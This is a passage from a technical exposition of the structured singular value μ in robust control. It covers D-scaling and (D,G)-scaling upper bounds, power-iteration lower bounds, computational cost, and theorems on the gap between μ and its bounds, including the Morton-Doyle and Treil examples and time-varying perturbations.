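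Fu drew a similar conclusion from his more pessimistic theorem. He suggested concentrating on small and medium-sized problems, using whatever structure a problem has, or looking for a different measure of robustness. He also thought it worth searching for algorithms that take exponential time in the worst case but perform well in practice.

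## How the upper and lower bounds are computed

The small-gain test gives different guarantees for the same loop depending on whether a signal is measured in metres or centimetres. D-scaling, the standard upper bound on μ, is computed by searching for the units that give the best guarantee.

### D-scaling

Let D be an invertible matrix that commutes with every allowed perturbation, so that DΔ = ΔD. Then Δ = D⁻¹ΔD, and

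det(I − MΔ) = det(I − MD⁻¹ΔD) = det(I − DMD⁻¹Δ),

where the last step uses the rule det(I − AB) = det(I − BA). The same perturbations therefore destabilize M and DMD⁻¹, and the two matrices have the same μ. Since μ never exceeds the largest singular value,

μ(M) = μ(DMD⁻¹) ≤ σ̄(DMD⁻¹).

This holds for every such D. D-scaling means choosing D to make the right-hand side as small as possible.

The block structure determines which D's are available. A separate scalar unknown contributes one free positive number to D. A full block contributes a positive multiple of the identity, because only multiples of the identity commute with every matrix. A repeated scalar δI commutes with every matrix of its size, so its part of D can be any invertible matrix of that size. D-scaling gives the exact answer for the two extreme structures of the first section. With a single full block, D cancels out and leaves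 σ̄(M). With Δ = δI, a suitable D brings the bound arbitrarily close to ρ(M).

Treil's matrix M = [1, R; 0, 1], with two separate unknowns, shows what D can do in between. With D = diag(d, 1),

DMD⁻¹ = [1, dR; 0, 1],

so shrinking d shrinks the entry that misled the small-gain test. For R = 100, the bound is about 100 at d = 1, 1.62 at d = 0.01, 1.05 at d = 0.001 and 1.005 at d = 0.0001. It approaches the true μ of 1 without reaching it, because D is not invertible at d = 0.

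In the actuator-and-sensor loop, complex μ peaks at ω = 0.5. At that frequency, the off-diagonal entries of M are in the ratio 1 to 2 if the output is in metres and 1 to 20,000 if it is in centimetres. The best d makes the two entries equal, and it is √2 for metres and 100√2 for centimetres. The largest singular value is then √2 in both cases, which is the true μ.

### A matrix inequality for the best D

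Trying out values of d is practical for two unknowns but not for fifty. Fortunately, the search for D becomes much easier after a change of variable. Write Mᴴ for the conjugate transpose of M. The largest singular value of DMD⁻¹ is below β exactly when

(DMD⁻¹)ᴴ(DMD⁻¹) − β²I

is negative definite, which means that xᴴ(…)x is negative for every nonzero vector x. Multiplying by Dᴴ on the left and D on the right does not change this property, and it gives

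MᴴPM − β²P < 0, with P = DᴴD.

This is a linear matrix inequality, because the unknown P enters only linearly. If two matrices P satisfy it, so does every weighted average of them, which means the valid P's form a convex set. A solver that improves its answer step by step therefore cannot get stuck at a poor one. For a given β, a standard solver determines whether a valid P exists, and repeatedly halving an interval of β's then finds the smallest β that works. *Structured Singular Value of a Repeated Complex Full-Block Uncertainty* (Mushtaq, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2022) treats the two steps as one "generalized eigenvalue problem".

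For Treil's matrix and P = diag(p, 1), the inequality holds when β > 1 and

p < (β² − 1)²/(β²R²).

With R = 100 and β = 1.01, the limit on p is about 4 × 10⁻⁸, so choosing p = 3 × 10⁻⁸ proves that μ is below 1.01. Values this extreme can cause numerical problems, and Mushtaq and colleagues limit how unequal the scales may become.

We can also see directly why P is a certificate. Suppose the inequality holds, but some allowed Δ of size at most 1/β lets signals circulate, so that u = Mv and v = Δu with v ≠ 0. The inequality gives uᴴPu < β²vᴴPv, or |Du| < β|Dv|. But Dv = DΔu = ΔDu, so β|Dv| ≤ |Du|. This is a contradiction, so no such Δ exists.

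The argument needs only a valid P and not the best one. A solver that stops early returns a certificate that is more conservative than necessary but still correct. This makes cheap methods attractive. One of them, Osborne's iteration, replaces the largest singular value with the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared magnitudes of all the entries. For separate scalars, it adjusts one scale at a time by the formula

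dᵢ = (column sum / row sum)^(1/4),

where the sums run over the squared magnitudes of the off-diagonal entries in column i and row i. In the loop at ω = 0.5, with the output in metres, this gives d₁ = (4/1)^(1/4) = √2 in one step. In general the D that minimizes the Frobenius norm is not the best one for μ, but it makes a good starting point for a more accurate solver.

### Adding G for real unknowns

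D-scaling gives the same bound whether an unknown is real or complex. In the loop with two real gain errors, it certifies a margin of 0.71, while the true margin is 1. Fan, Tits and Doyle introduced a tighter upper bound for such problems in 1991. It adds a second matrix, which the literature calls G, although it has nothing to do with the machine's model G of the first section. This G is Hermitian (equal to its own conjugate transpose) and satisfies GΔ = ΔᴴG for every allowed Δ. These conditions force it to be zero on the complex blocks. On each separate real unknown it is one real number, and on a repeated real unknown it is a Hermitian matrix. The new inequality is

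MᴴPM + i(GM − MᴴG) − β²P < 0.

If some P and G satisfy it, then μ(M) is at most β. The proof is the same as before except for the new term, which contributes i(vᴴGu − uᴴGv). Since v = Δu,

vᴴGu = uᴴΔᴴGu = uᴴGΔu = uᴴGv,

and the contribution is zero. The term thus has no effect on signals that an allowed perturbation can produce, but it can be negative for other signals, and this allows the inequality to hold at a smaller β. For one real unknown, it is a test of phase. A real δ can stretch, shrink or reverse a signal but cannot shift its phase by, say, 90 degrees, and G removes such shifts from consideration.

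The smallest example is the single number M = i with one real δ. The equation 1 − iδ = 0 has no real solution, so μ = 0, but D-scaling gives an upper bound of 1 for every D. With P = 1 and G = g, the inequality becomes 1 − 2g − β² < 0. It holds for every β > 0 when g = 1/2, so the bound falls to 0, the value of μ. For M = 1 + ib with a small positive b, the bound is also 0, but g must be about 1/(2b), which is 50 at b = 0.01. At b = 0 no g lowers the bound, and it jumps to 1, as μ does.

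For the actuator-and-sensor loop at ω = 0.5, with K = 1, we can choose P = diag(1, 1/2) and G = diag(2/3, 1/3). The first two terms of the inequality then add up to (2/3)P, so it holds for every β above √(2/3), or about 0.82. D-scaling alone gives 1.41 and the true real μ at this frequency is 0, so (D,G)-scaling improves the bound but leaves it far from exact. The same calculation at a general frequency gives 1/√(1 + |ω|) as the best (D,G) bound. This peaks at 1, at zero frequency, so (D,G)-scaling certifies the full margin of 1 for the whole loop.

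The inequality is linear in P and G together, so the same kind of solver finds both. According to an online survey of μ algorithms by ONERA, the French aerospace laboratory, a solver for linear matrix inequalities finds the best bound, while gradient descent is faster but can stop before reaching it.

### Multipliers

Another type of certificate is never worse than (D,G)-scaling and is sometimes strictly better. It uses a fixed matrix C, known as a multiplier. Suppose that

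C(I − ΔM) + (I − ΔM)ᴴCᴴ > 0

for every allowed Δ of size at most 1/β. Then I − ΔM cannot be singular, because a nonzero v with (I − ΔM)v = 0 would make vᴴ(…)v equal to zero. Again μ is at most β.

For M = [0, 1; i, 0] and two real unknowns, det(I − MΔ) = 1 − iδ₁δ₂, which is never zero. The true μ is therefore 0. The best (D,G) bound is 1. With C = I, the left-hand side above is

[2, −δ₁ + iδ₂; −δ₁ − iδ₂, 2],

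which is positive definite whenever δ₁² + δ₂² < 4. This covers all real errors smaller than √2, so μ is at most 1/√2, or about 0.71. The improvement comes from the right angle between the contributions of δ₁ and δ₂ in the complex plane. Because both unknowns are real, the two contributions can never line up.

The drawback of multipliers is the number of conditions. If all the unknowns are real, the left-hand side is linear in Δ, so it is enough to check the corners, but m unknowns have 2ᵐ corners. Any complex blocks need their own D-scaling. One can also use corners for a few of the real unknowns and scaling matrices for the rest. The resulting bound lies between the full multiplier bound and the (D,G) bound, and the computation grows exponentially only with the number of unknowns treated by corners. Even the full multiplier bound can be far from μ, as the example shows.

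### The lower bound as a maximum

Every allowed Δ that makes I − MΔ singular proves that μ is at least 1/σ̄(Δ). If all the blocks are complex, any allowed matrix Q of size 1 leads to such a Δ. Let λ be the eigenvalue of QM with the largest magnitude, and suppose it is not zero. Then I − (Q/λ)M is singular, and so is I − M(Q/λ). The perturbation Q/λ has the allowed structure and size 1/|λ|, so

μ(M) ≥ ρ(QM).

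No larger value is possible, and some Q attains μ. Such a Q comes from multiplying the smallest destabilizing perturbation by μ.

Packard and Doyle show that we can restrict the search to unitary Q, those with QᴴQ = I. For separate scalars this means that every diagonal entry has magnitude 1 and only its phase is free. The reason is that some smallest destabilizing perturbation uses all its unknowns at full size. Suppose that one δ were smaller than the others. We could then shrink the others slightly and restore det(I − MΔ) = 0 by a small change in that δ, which would give a smaller destabilizing perturbation. The only exception is a δ that has no effect on the determinant at that point, and we can set such a δ to any size. For full blocks, a singular value decomposition reduces the problem to the same argument. Hence, for complex blocks,

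μ(M) = max ρ(QM) over all unitary Q of the allowed structure.

The matrix M = [a, a; −a, −a] from the first section has ρ(M) = 0, so Q = I gives only the trivial lower bound of 0. With Q = diag(1, −1), the spectral radius of QM is 2a, which equals μ.

So the lower bound has no gap in principle, unlike D-scaling, whose best value may lie above μ. But D-scaling is a convex problem and this maximization is not. A matrix with three separate unknowns shows one way to get stuck:

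M = [1, 1, 0; −1, −1, 0; 0, 0, 1].

At Q = I, ρ(QM) = 1. Small changes in the phases of Q leave this value at 1, so a method that searches by small improvements finds no improvement there. But Q = diag(1, −1, 1) gives ρ(QM) = 2, the true μ.

### The power iteration

The usual way to look for a good Q is a power iteration. The ordinary version finds the largest eigenvalue of a matrix by multiplying a vector by the matrix again and again and rescaling it each time. Packard and Doyle's version works with four vectors, a, b, z and w, divided into parts that match the blocks of Δ. It starts with b and w of length 1 and repeats four steps:

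1. Compute Mb and divide it by its length β to get a.
2. Compute z from a and w. For a repeated scalar block, the part of z is the part of w, multiplied by the phase of wᴴa. For a full block, it is the part of a, rescaled to the length of w.
3. Compute Mᴴz and divide it by its length to get w.
4. Compute b from a and w. For a repeated scalar block, the part of b is the part of a, multiplied by the phase of aᴴw. For a full block, it is the part of w, rescaled to the length of a.

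Here b is the signal that enters M, and a is the rescaled signal that comes out. Step 4 constructs a perturbation that turns a back into b. The vectors z and w serve the same purpose for the left eigenvector, and they indicate how a change in each block would affect the eigenvalue. At a local maximum, no small change in any block can increase the eigenvalue. For separate complex unknowns, this means the conjugate of the left eigenvector's entry times the right eigenvector's entry has the same phase in every channel.

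For a scalar that appears only once, the rules simplify so that z takes its magnitude from w and its phase from a, while b takes its magnitude from a and its phase from w. An example is M = [1, 1; −1, −1], starting with b = (0.8, 0.6) and w = (0.6, 0.8). Step 1 gives Mb = (1.4, −1.4), so β is 1.98 and a is (0.71, −0.71). Step 2 gives z = (0.6, −0.8). Step 3 gives w = (0.71, 0.71), and step 4 gives b = (0.71, 0.71). In the next round, β is 2 and the vectors stop changing. The perturbation that turns a into b is Q = diag(1, −1), so Δ = Q/2 = diag(1/2, −1/2), which is the failure we found by hand in the first section.

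Any equilibrium of the iteration gives a valid lower bound, as Mushtaq and colleagues show in a short proof. At an equilibrium, Mb = βa. The rules in step 4 preserve the length of each full block and multiply each repeated scalar block by a pure phase, so b = Qa for some allowed Q of size 1. Setting Δ = Q/β gives ΔMb = b, so I − ΔM is singular. Since Δ has size 1/β, μ is at least β. The proof does not assume that Q is a local or global maximum.

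In the ordinary power method, only the largest eigenvalue is a stable equilibrium. Packard and Doyle found that this iteration can have several stable equilibria with different values of β, and the starting vectors determine which one it reaches. It can even settle at a β below ρ(M), even though ρ(M) can be computed without any search. The flat spot in the 3 × 3 example is unstable, because almost any signal in the first two channels, however small, doubles at every step while the signal in the third stays constant. But each step depends only on the current signals, so the iteration doesn't show whether a very different combination of phases would give a larger β.

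The iteration can also cycle, repeating the same sequence of vectors, which Packard and Doyle saw more often with large repeated scalar blocks. It then does not produce a b that satisfies b = QMb/β, so β is not guaranteed to be a lower bound. A run that cycles can still be useful because any Q from it gives the valid lower bound ρ(QM), which Mushtaq and colleagues use when their version does not converge. If Mb or one of the products wᴴa becomes zero, the next step is undefined. Packard and Doyle suggest restarting from other vectors, and report that this problem had not occurred with closed-loop systems from practice.

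### Changes for real blocks

With real unknowns, dividing Q by a complex eigenvalue would produce a perturbation that the structure does not allow. In *A Lower Bound for the Mixed Problem*, Young and Doyle (1997) therefore replace the spectral radius with the largest magnitude among the real eigenvalues of QM. They also let the real entries of Q take any value between −1 and 1, because the argument for keeping complex unknowns at full size depends on small changes of phase, which a real unknown cannot make.

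For a repeated real block, steps 2 and 4 become z = qw and b = qa, and the iteration must also find q. Just before each of these steps, it computes

α = sgn(q)·|b|/|a| + Re(aᴴw)

from the latest vectors. If |α| is less than 1, the new q is α. Otherwise q is 1 or −1, with the sign of α. At an equilibrium the first term equals q, so α = q + Re(aᴴw). A q strictly between the limits can then persist only if Re(aᴴw) = 0, so that a small change in q has no first-order effect on the eigenvalue. At q = 1 the real part must be zero or positive, which means that only a forbidden increase in q could help. At q = −1 the signs are reversed. Any equilibrium again gives a valid lower bound. If the two lengths computed in steps 1 and 3 differ, both are real eigenvalues of QM, and the larger one is the bound.

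According to ONERA, the power iteration usually converges for complex and mixed problems, but it often cycles without producing a bound when all the unknowns are real. Its survey describes several alternatives. A gain-based algorithm replaces the original problem with a series of searches for the real perturbation that maximizes the loop's worst amplification. A method by Ferreres and Biannic first adds a small amount of complex uncertainty to each real unknown, which usually makes the power iteration converge. It then removes this addition and solves a series of linear programs to look for the smallest real perturbation that brings one of the system's modes to the edge of instability. Other methods apply a general nonlinear optimizer directly to the definition of μ. All of these methods can stop at a perturbation larger than necessary.

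The power iteration uses M only through the products Mb and Mᴴz. Guerrero, Lakshminarayanan and Rojas (2025) extended it to estimate a lower bound from experimental data, without first identifying a model of the system.

### Checking the results

An upper-bound computation returns β, P and, if there are real blocks, G. Anyone who has M can check the result by computing the eigenvalues of two Hermitian matrices. The eigenvalues of P must all be positive, and those of the left-hand side of the inequality must all be negative. The check does not depend on how the solver found P and G. Since μ is NP-hard to compute, we should expect some safe systems to have no such certificate.

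The search for a lower bound returns a perturbation Δ, and we can test it by computing det(I − MΔ). Real errors can go straight into a simulation. A complex δ has to become a dynamic component with the same gain and phase shift at the frequency in question. For the smallest complex failure of the actuator-and-sensor loop, δ₁ = δ₂ = −0.5 − 0.5i, the filter

δ(s) = 0.707 · (0.207 − s)/(0.207 + s)

is stable, has gain 0.707 at every frequency, and equals −0.5 − 0.5i at ω = 0.5. With this filter as the error in both the actuator and the sensor, the loop sustains an oscillation at that frequency.

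A robustness certificate must cover every frequency, although a counterexample needs only one. ONERA warns that solvers usually compute the upper bound on a finite grid of frequencies, which can miss a narrow peak of μ. The reported margin is then too large, even if the bound is correct at every grid point. Some methods avoid this by calculating the interval around each grid point where the bound remains valid, then adding points until the intervals cover the whole frequency range.

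### Cost

Packard and Doyle found that the running time of the power iteration grew roughly as n², where n is the size of M. Multiplying a full matrix by a vector also takes about n² operations, so the number of steps seems to have increased little with n.

The time needed to compute the upper bound depends on the solver and the block structure. Each separate unknown adds one number to P, but an unknown repeated r times adds r², and the same holds for G if the unknown is real. Mushtaq and colleagues compared running times on a model of a fluid between two plates, with 225,000 matrices of 270 rows and 90 columns. The uncertainty in the model was one full block repeated three times. On a 12-core desktop computer, a gradient-based solver for the matrix inequality took about 4 hours, and a power iteration adapted to this structure took 22 minutes. When they treated the three blocks as independent,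 Osborne's iteration took about 2 minutes and the standard power iteration about 4. The upper bound from Osborne's iteration was more conservative, because independent blocks allow more perturbations.

Exponential-time methods become impractical with far fewer unknowns than methods that compute bounds in polynomial time. ONERA describes an exponential-time method for separate real unknowns that looks for a failure with all but two of the unknowns at their limits. For N unknowns, it needs N(N − 1)·2^(N−3) searches for each trial size of the perturbation, or about 11,500 for 10 unknowns and 50 million for 20. The algorithm in *Practical computation of the mixed μ problem* (1992), which computes polynomial-time upper and lower bounds, appeared to handle up to about 100 unknowns with a reasonable amount of computation.

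These running times are for computing the bounds, not closing the gap between them. Young and Doyle conclude in *Properties of the mixed μ problem and its bounds* that, for large problems, the techniques of the time could guarantee easy computation of μ only when μ equals its upper bound.

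## Theorems on the gap between μ and its upper bound

For a block structure with S repeated complex scalar blocks and F full complex blocks, the D-scaling upper bound equals μ for every matrix M if 2S + F ≤ 3. A complex scalar that appears only once counts as a full block of size one. Packard and Doyle assembled this rule from results that include Raymond Redheffer's 1959 solution for two full blocks and Doyle's 1982 solution for three. They also gave counterexamples for structures where 2S + F is larger than three.

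Meinsma, Shrivastava and Fu (1997) extended the rule to mixed μ and (D,G)-scaling in *A Dual Formulation of Mixed μ and on the Losslessness of (D,G) Scaling*. A real parameter counts as two, whether or not it is repeated. The bound is therefore always exact for one real parameter and one full complex block, but it can exceed μ for two real parameters, or for one real parameter and two complex blocks.

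The actuator-and-sensor loop with complex errors has a total of two, which is why D-scaling gave its true μ of √2. Adding a performance block raises the total to three, and the bound is still exact. Adding a third uncertain component as well raises it to four, and the bound is no longer guaranteed to be exact.

### Balanced signals

Suppose that we have already rescaled M with the best D. The upper bound is then its largest singular value σ. Take an input v of length 1 that M stretches by the full factor σ, and let u = Mv/σ, which also has length 1. For each block j, compare the energy that comes out with the energy that goes in:

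eⱼ = |uⱼ|² − |vⱼ|².

With F full blocks, these differences add up to zero, so the first F − 1 determine the last. Packard and Doyle write ∇ for the set of all lists (e₁, …, e_{F−1}) that such inputs produce.

If ∇ contains zero, the upper bound is exact. Some input v then has |uⱼ| = |vⱼ| in every block, so for each block a unitary matrix Qⱼ maps uⱼ to vⱼ. These Qⱼ form an allowed Q with QMv = σv, so the lower bound ρ(QM) reaches σ and μ = σ. Packard and Doyle also prove the converse.

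The scaling is optimal under a weaker condition, that zero lies in the convex hull of ∇, the set of all weighted averages of its points. If we lower the weight of each block j in P by a small amount αzⱼ, the squared gain of the input v falls by about ασ² times the sum of the zⱼeⱼ. To improve the bound, we need numbers zⱼ that make this sum positive at every point of ∇. Such numbers exist only if ∇ lies strictly on one side of a plane through zero, which is impossible exactly when zero lies in the convex hull. A gap therefore arises when some weighted average of inputs is balanced in every block but no single input is.

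If only one input direction attains σ, ∇ is a single point and equals its convex hull, so the bound is exact. But minimizing the largest singular value tends to lower it until it equals the second largest, so several directions often attain σ at the optimum.

A counting argument shows why three full blocks are the limit. We can describe a weighted mix of inputs by a positive semidefinite matrix W, whose rank r is the number of independent inputs in the mix. With F full blocks, W must satisfy F conditions: the weights add up to 1, and the first F − 1 blocks balance on average. Hermitian matrices on an r-dimensional space have r² real parameters. If r² is larger than F, we can change W without violating any condition until its rank drops, and repeat this until r² is at most F. With three blocks, the process ends at r = 1, a single balanced input, but with four it can stop at r = 2.

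For real M, such as the response of a loop at zero frequency, *Five-Full-Block Structured Singular Values of Real Matrices Equal Their Upper Bounds* (2020) proves that the bound is exact for up to five full complex blocks. The number five comes from the same kind of count as before. W can now be real and symmetric, with r(r + 1)/2 parameters, so with five blocks the process ends at r = 2 or earlier. Two real inputs x and y can then be merged into one complex input x + iy, whose energy in each block is the sum of theirs, so the result is again a single balanced input. The resulting perturbation is usually complex. Packard and Doyle show that a real M always has a smallest destabilizing perturbation that is real when there are two full blocks, but may not when there are three.

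A repeated scalar imposes a stricter condition. Because δI can change only the size and phase of a signal, the block's output must equal its input up to a phase. For one repeated scalar and one full block, ∇ need not be convex, but Packard and Doyle prove that it contains zero whenever its convex hull does. Let A and B be the matrices that give the output and input of the repeated block. If a mix W is balanced, then AWAᴴ = BWBᴴ, so AW^½ = BW^½V for some unitary V. An eigenvector of V then gives a single signal for which the block's output and input differ only by a phase. The same structure describes the peak gain of a linear system, where the repeated scalar represents the delay in the system's internal states. Because the bound is exact for this structure, standard theorems on computing peak gains by matrix inequalities follow.

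For mixed μ, Meinsma and colleagues found a similar description. The (D,G) bound is at least α exactly when some nonzero positive semidefinite W meets certain conditions, and μ is at least α exactly when a W of rank one meets them. Their description also gives a short proof of Peter Young's theorem that the (D,G) bound is exact for every block structure if M has rank one.

### A gap with four blocks

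Morton and Doyle constructed the standard example of a gap in 1985. It has four separate complex scalars and M = UVᴴ, where, to three decimals,

```
U =   0.650    0                V =   0                0.650
      0.460    0.460                  0.460           -0.460
      0.460    0.460i                 0.460           -0.460i
     -0.393    0.537+0.537i           0.537-0.537i     0.393
```

The columns of U are perpendicular and have length 1, and so are those of V. M therefore has two singular values equal to 1 and two equal to 0. The inputs that it stretches most are v = Vη, where η = (η₁, η₂) has length 1, and the corresponding outputs are u = Uη. The energy differences in the first three channels are

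e₁ = 0.42(|η₁|² − |η₂|²),

e₂ = 0.85 Re(η̄₁η₂),

e₃ = −0.85 Im(η̄₁η₂).

An input is balanced only if e₁, e₂ and e₃ are all zero. The first condition requires η₁ and η₂ to have equal magnitude, the second requires them to be at right angles in the complex plane, and the third requires them to lie on one line through the origin. Two nonzero numbers cannot meet both the second and third conditions, so no input is balanced and μ is below 1. As η varies, the point (e₁, e₂, e₃) covers the surface of a sphere of radius 0.42 centred at zero, so zero lies in the convex hull of the surface but not on the surface itself.

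We can also check directly that no D improves on the bound of 1. Each row of U has the same length as the corresponding row of V, so for any weights P, the two columns of U have the same total weighted energy as the two columns of V. M maps the columns of V to those of U, so if it reduces the weighted energy of one column, it must increase that of the other.

Packard and Doyle searched extensively over the unitary matrices Q and reported a μ of about 0.873. This is only a lower bound, but just three phases matter here, so a search can cover them finely. The certificate guarantees a margin of 1, while the true margin is about 1.15.

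### Larger gaps with repeated or real unknowns

A repeated scalar can produce a much larger gap in a matrix of the same size. Packard and Doyle consider a loop with two separate complex scalars, δ₁ and δ₂, around the matrix

G(δ) = [0, 1/τ; τ, 0], with τ = (1 − aδ)/(1 + aδ) and 0 < a < 1.

The third unknown δ appears twice in the full 4 × 4 matrix M. For every δ of magnitude up to 1, τ cancels, so the determinant used to test the loop's stability is 1 − δ₁δ₂. It is zero only if δ₁ or δ₂ has magnitude at least 1, so μ = 1.

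The best units for the two channels, however, depend on τ. As δ goes from −1 to 1, τ falls from (1 + a)/(1 − a) to (1 − a)/(1 + a). D-scaling has to choose one set of units for all values of δ, and the resulting bound is at least

(a + 1 + √(a² + 6a + 1))/2.

This is 1.78 at a = 0.5 and approaches 1 + √2, or about 2.41, as a approaches 1. The certified margin can therefore fall to about 0.41 when the true margin is 1.

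Meinsma and colleagues give a small example for a real unknown. Their matrix is M = [0, 1, i; i, 0, 1; 1, 1, 0], with a real δ₁ and complex δ₂ and δ₃. The loop fails when

δ₂δ₃ + iδ₁(δ₂ + δ₃) = 1.

If δ₁ could be complex, δ₁ = −i/√3 and δ₂ = δ₃ = 1/√3 would satisfy this equation, and μ would be √3. When δ₁ must be real, no perturbation smaller than 1 satisfies the equation, but one of size 1 does, for example δ₁ = 0 and δ₂ = δ₃ = 1. Mixed μ is therefore 1. The best (D,G) bound is still √3, the same as μ for complex δ₁, so it certifies a margin of only 0.58.

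### Can the gap grow without limit?

In *On the gap between structured singular values and their upper bounds*, Megretski (1993) used a geometric description of the gap for complex μ to prove that it grows at most linearly with the number of blocks. For n separate complex scalars, the upper bound is at most Cn times μ, where C is a fixed constant. In numerical experiments, the ratio of the upper bound to μ was far smaller. Treil reports a conjecture, which he traces to Toker and de Jager, that a single constant bounds this ratio for all n, and that the constant might be as small as 2. The constant could be 2 only if no scalars are repeated, since the ratio in the previous example exceeds 2.

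Treil proved that the conjecture is false, even for separate scalars. He first replaces the matrix with an operator on functions defined on a smooth closed curve Γ in the complex plane. Each point of the curve acts as a channel, so a diagonal perturbation multiplies a function f by another function φ. The operator is the Cauchy integral,

(Sf)(t) = (1/πi) ∫ f(s)/(s − t) ds,

taken along Γ. Where s meets t, the integral omits a small symmetric piece of the curve and takes the limit as that piece shrinks.

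S has μ = 1 for every such curve that does not cross itself. Each function on the curve is the sum of a part Pf that extends smoothly (analytically) to the region inside and a part Qf that extends to the region outside and vanishes at infinity. S leaves the first part unchanged and reverses the sign of the second. The constant perturbation φ = 1 therefore makes I − φS singular, so μ is at least 1. For smaller perturbations, Treil writes

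I − φS = (1 + φ)(aP + Q), with a = (1 − φ)/(1 + φ).

If the maximum of |φ| is below 1, the function a takes all its values in a sector narrower than a half-plane. The operator aP + Q is then invertible by a classical theorem on singular integrals, so the loop is stable.

The best scaled norm does depend on the shape of the curve. Suppose Γ winds back and forth so densely that a disc of radius r contains a length Ar of it, with A large. Treil cuts the disc into four pieces containing equal lengths of Γ and picks two that touch in at most one point. If s lies in one piece and t in the other, the directions of s − t all lie within a right angle. With suitable phases in f, the contributions of 1/(s − t) then add up instead of cancelling, and the gain from one piece to the other is proportional to A. A scaling that reduces this gain increases the gain in the opposite direction, so every scaled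 norm is at least about A/44, while μ remains 1.

Treil obtains matrices by dividing the curve into short arcs and averaging over them. The matrices need not have μ = 1, but he proves that μ stays below about 10 when the arcs are short enough, while the scaled norm still grows in proportion to A. A curve that winds enough therefore makes the ratio arbitrarily large. If the constant of 1/44 carries over to the matrices, the proof guarantees a ratio above 2 only when A exceeds about 900, which requires a very large matrix. The theorem is therefore consistent with the small ratios found in numerical experiments.

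Treil's proof does not show how fast the worst ratio grows with n. He suspected that Megretski's linear limit is far too high and that the true rate is closer to log n. He also asked for good estimates at small n and for an algebraic example that does not need singular integrals. Ball, Groenewald and ter Horst (2014), in *Bounded Real Lemma and Structured Singular Value Versus Diagonal Scaling*, cite Treil for the claim that the ratio is unbounded even when the number of blocks is fixed. Treil's theorem does not show this, because the number of blocks in his matrices grows. For separate complex scalars, the claim would also contradict Megretski's limit.

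D-scaling runs in polynomial time, so by Megretski's theorem it also approximates complex μ to within a factor proportional to n. Real μ has no such guarantee when unknowns repeat, unless P = NP. In *Approximation of Complex µ*, Fu posed two questions about whether a fast algorithm could do better. The first is whether it is NP-hard to approximate complex μ to within some small relative error, and the second is whether it is NP-hard for every constant relative error, however large. He conjectured that both answers are yes and rated the difficulty of the first question "moderate" and the second "difficult".

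Treil's theorem rules out a constant-factor guarantee for D-scaling, but not for other fast algorithms. If Fu's second conjecture and Treil's guess of log n are both right, no fast algorithm can guarantee a constant factor, and the worst-case ratio of the D-scaling bound to μ grows only as log n.

### Perturbations that vary with time

The definition of μ assumes that perturbations do not change over time. A perturbation can have memory, as a filter does, but it must always respond in the same way. If perturbations can vary with time, one smaller than 1/μ can sometimes destabilize the loop.

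Packard and Doyle's counterexample for two repeated scalars shows what can happen. With particular numbers, it describes a system whose state x changes at each step to A(δ)x, where

A(δ) = [0, τ; 1/(2τ), 0] and τ = (2 − δ)/(2 + δ).

For any constant δ of magnitude at most 1, applying A(δ) twice multiplies the state by 1/2, so the system is stable. At the two extremes, A(1) = [0, 1/3; 3/2, 0] and A(−1) = [0, 3; 1/6, 0]. But if δ alternates between 1 and −1, every two steps multiply the first component by 4.5. Here μ is below 1, but the D-scaling bound is at least 1.

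Time variation also closes the gap in Morton and Doyle's example. Let the input to M alternate between the two columns of V, so that the output alternates between the columns of U. The following perturbations, all of size 1, turn this output back into the input:

- The first channel delays its signal by one step.
- The second and third channels reverse the sign of their signals at every second step.
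- The fourth channel delays its signal by one step and multiplies it by −1 and −i in turn.

The loop then sustains the alternating signal indefinitely. A time-invariant perturbation must have size at least about 1.15 to do this, but the D-scaling margin of 1 is exact for time-varying perturbations.

The same idea explains the general result. A time-varying perturbation has to balance the energy in its block only over the whole signal, not at each moment. The loop can therefore run through several inputs in turn and achieve an average that no single input achieves. Zero then only needs to lie in the convex hull of ∇, which it always does at the best scaling.

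If the separate perturbations are allowed to be nonlinear, or linear and time-varying, the margin equals the one that D-scaling certifies. Treil attributes the theorems that show this to Shamma, to Poolla and Tikku, and to Megretski and himself. Ball and colleagues credit Fernando Paganini's 1996 dissertation with a version that includes repeated scalars, in which each uncertain number becomes an operator on whole sequences of signal values. Ball and colleagues extended this version to full blocks that are repeated or not square.

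For loops with dynamics, the theorem for arbitrary time variation requires the same D at all frequencies. The proof that D-scaling works depends on DΔ = ΔD, and a D that changes with frequency is a filter, which generally does not commute with a time-varying perturbation. Engineers usually choose a different D at each frequency, which gives a less restrictive test. Poolla and Tikku showed that this test is exact for perturbations that vary arbitrarily slowly.

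### One energy function for all perturbations

*Extended Matrix Cube Theorems with Applications to µ-Theory in Control* (Ben-Tal, Nemirovski and Roos, 2003) compares D-scaling with another way of proving stability. It considers a system whose state z changes to ΔMz at each step, where Δ is any allowed perturbation of size up to ρ and can differ from step to step. The system is stable if there is a positive definite matrix X, called a common Lyapunov certificate, for which zᴴXz falls at every step under every allowed Δ. Such an X exists for ρ up to a limit, ρ*.

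If each Δ may have its own X, the corresponding limit is 1/μ. Requiring the same X for every Δ is more restrictive, so ρ* is at most 1/μ. The margin that D-scaling certifies is a lower bound on ρ*, because the matrix P from D-scaling can serve as X. But X does not have to satisfy the block-structure constraint on P, so ρ* may be larger than the D-scaling margin.

Computing the exact margin ρ* is NP-hard in general, but Ben-Tal and colleagues proved that, without repeated scalar blocks, it is at most 4/π (about 1.27) times the D-scaling margin. This bound holds for any number and size of full blocks. With repeated scalar blocks, the factor is at most a constant times √d, where d is the size of the largest such block.

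D-scaling is therefore not exact for this question, but it is always close when there are no repeated scalars. For Treil's matrices, each constant perturbation remains harmless far beyond the certified margin, but no shared X exists beyond 1.27 times that margin. In Morton and Doyle's example, ρ* lies between 1 and about 1.15. The alternating system of the previous example has no shared X for δ = 1 and δ = −1, because the energy would have to fall at every step while the state grows.

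### Which perturbations can occur

Whether the gap matters to an engineer depends on what the uncertain block represents. A manufactured part may have an unknown stiffness that hardly changes during operation. A certificate that also covers rapid changes in stiffness is then conservative. The exactness theorems do not remove this conservatism, but they show that it comes from allowing perturbations that cannot occur. Treating a real gain error as complex causes conservatism in the same way.

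The larger set of perturbations may be more realistic for neglected dynamics. Ball and colleagues point out that it covers nonlinear behaviour the designer left out of the model. If that behaviour can vary with time or depend on signal size, 1/μ overstates how much error the loop can tolerate, and the D-scaling margin is safer.

Many real components lie between these cases, because they vary but not arbitrarily fast. An aircraft's mass, for example, falls gradually as it burns fuel. D-scaling with one D for all frequencies is tractable and exact when the engineer assumes almost nothing about how the perturbations vary. If the engineer assumes they are constant, the exact margin is 1/μ, which is NP-hard to compute. Treil regards this as an instance of a general principle, that knowing more about the uncertainty makes the margin harder to calculate.

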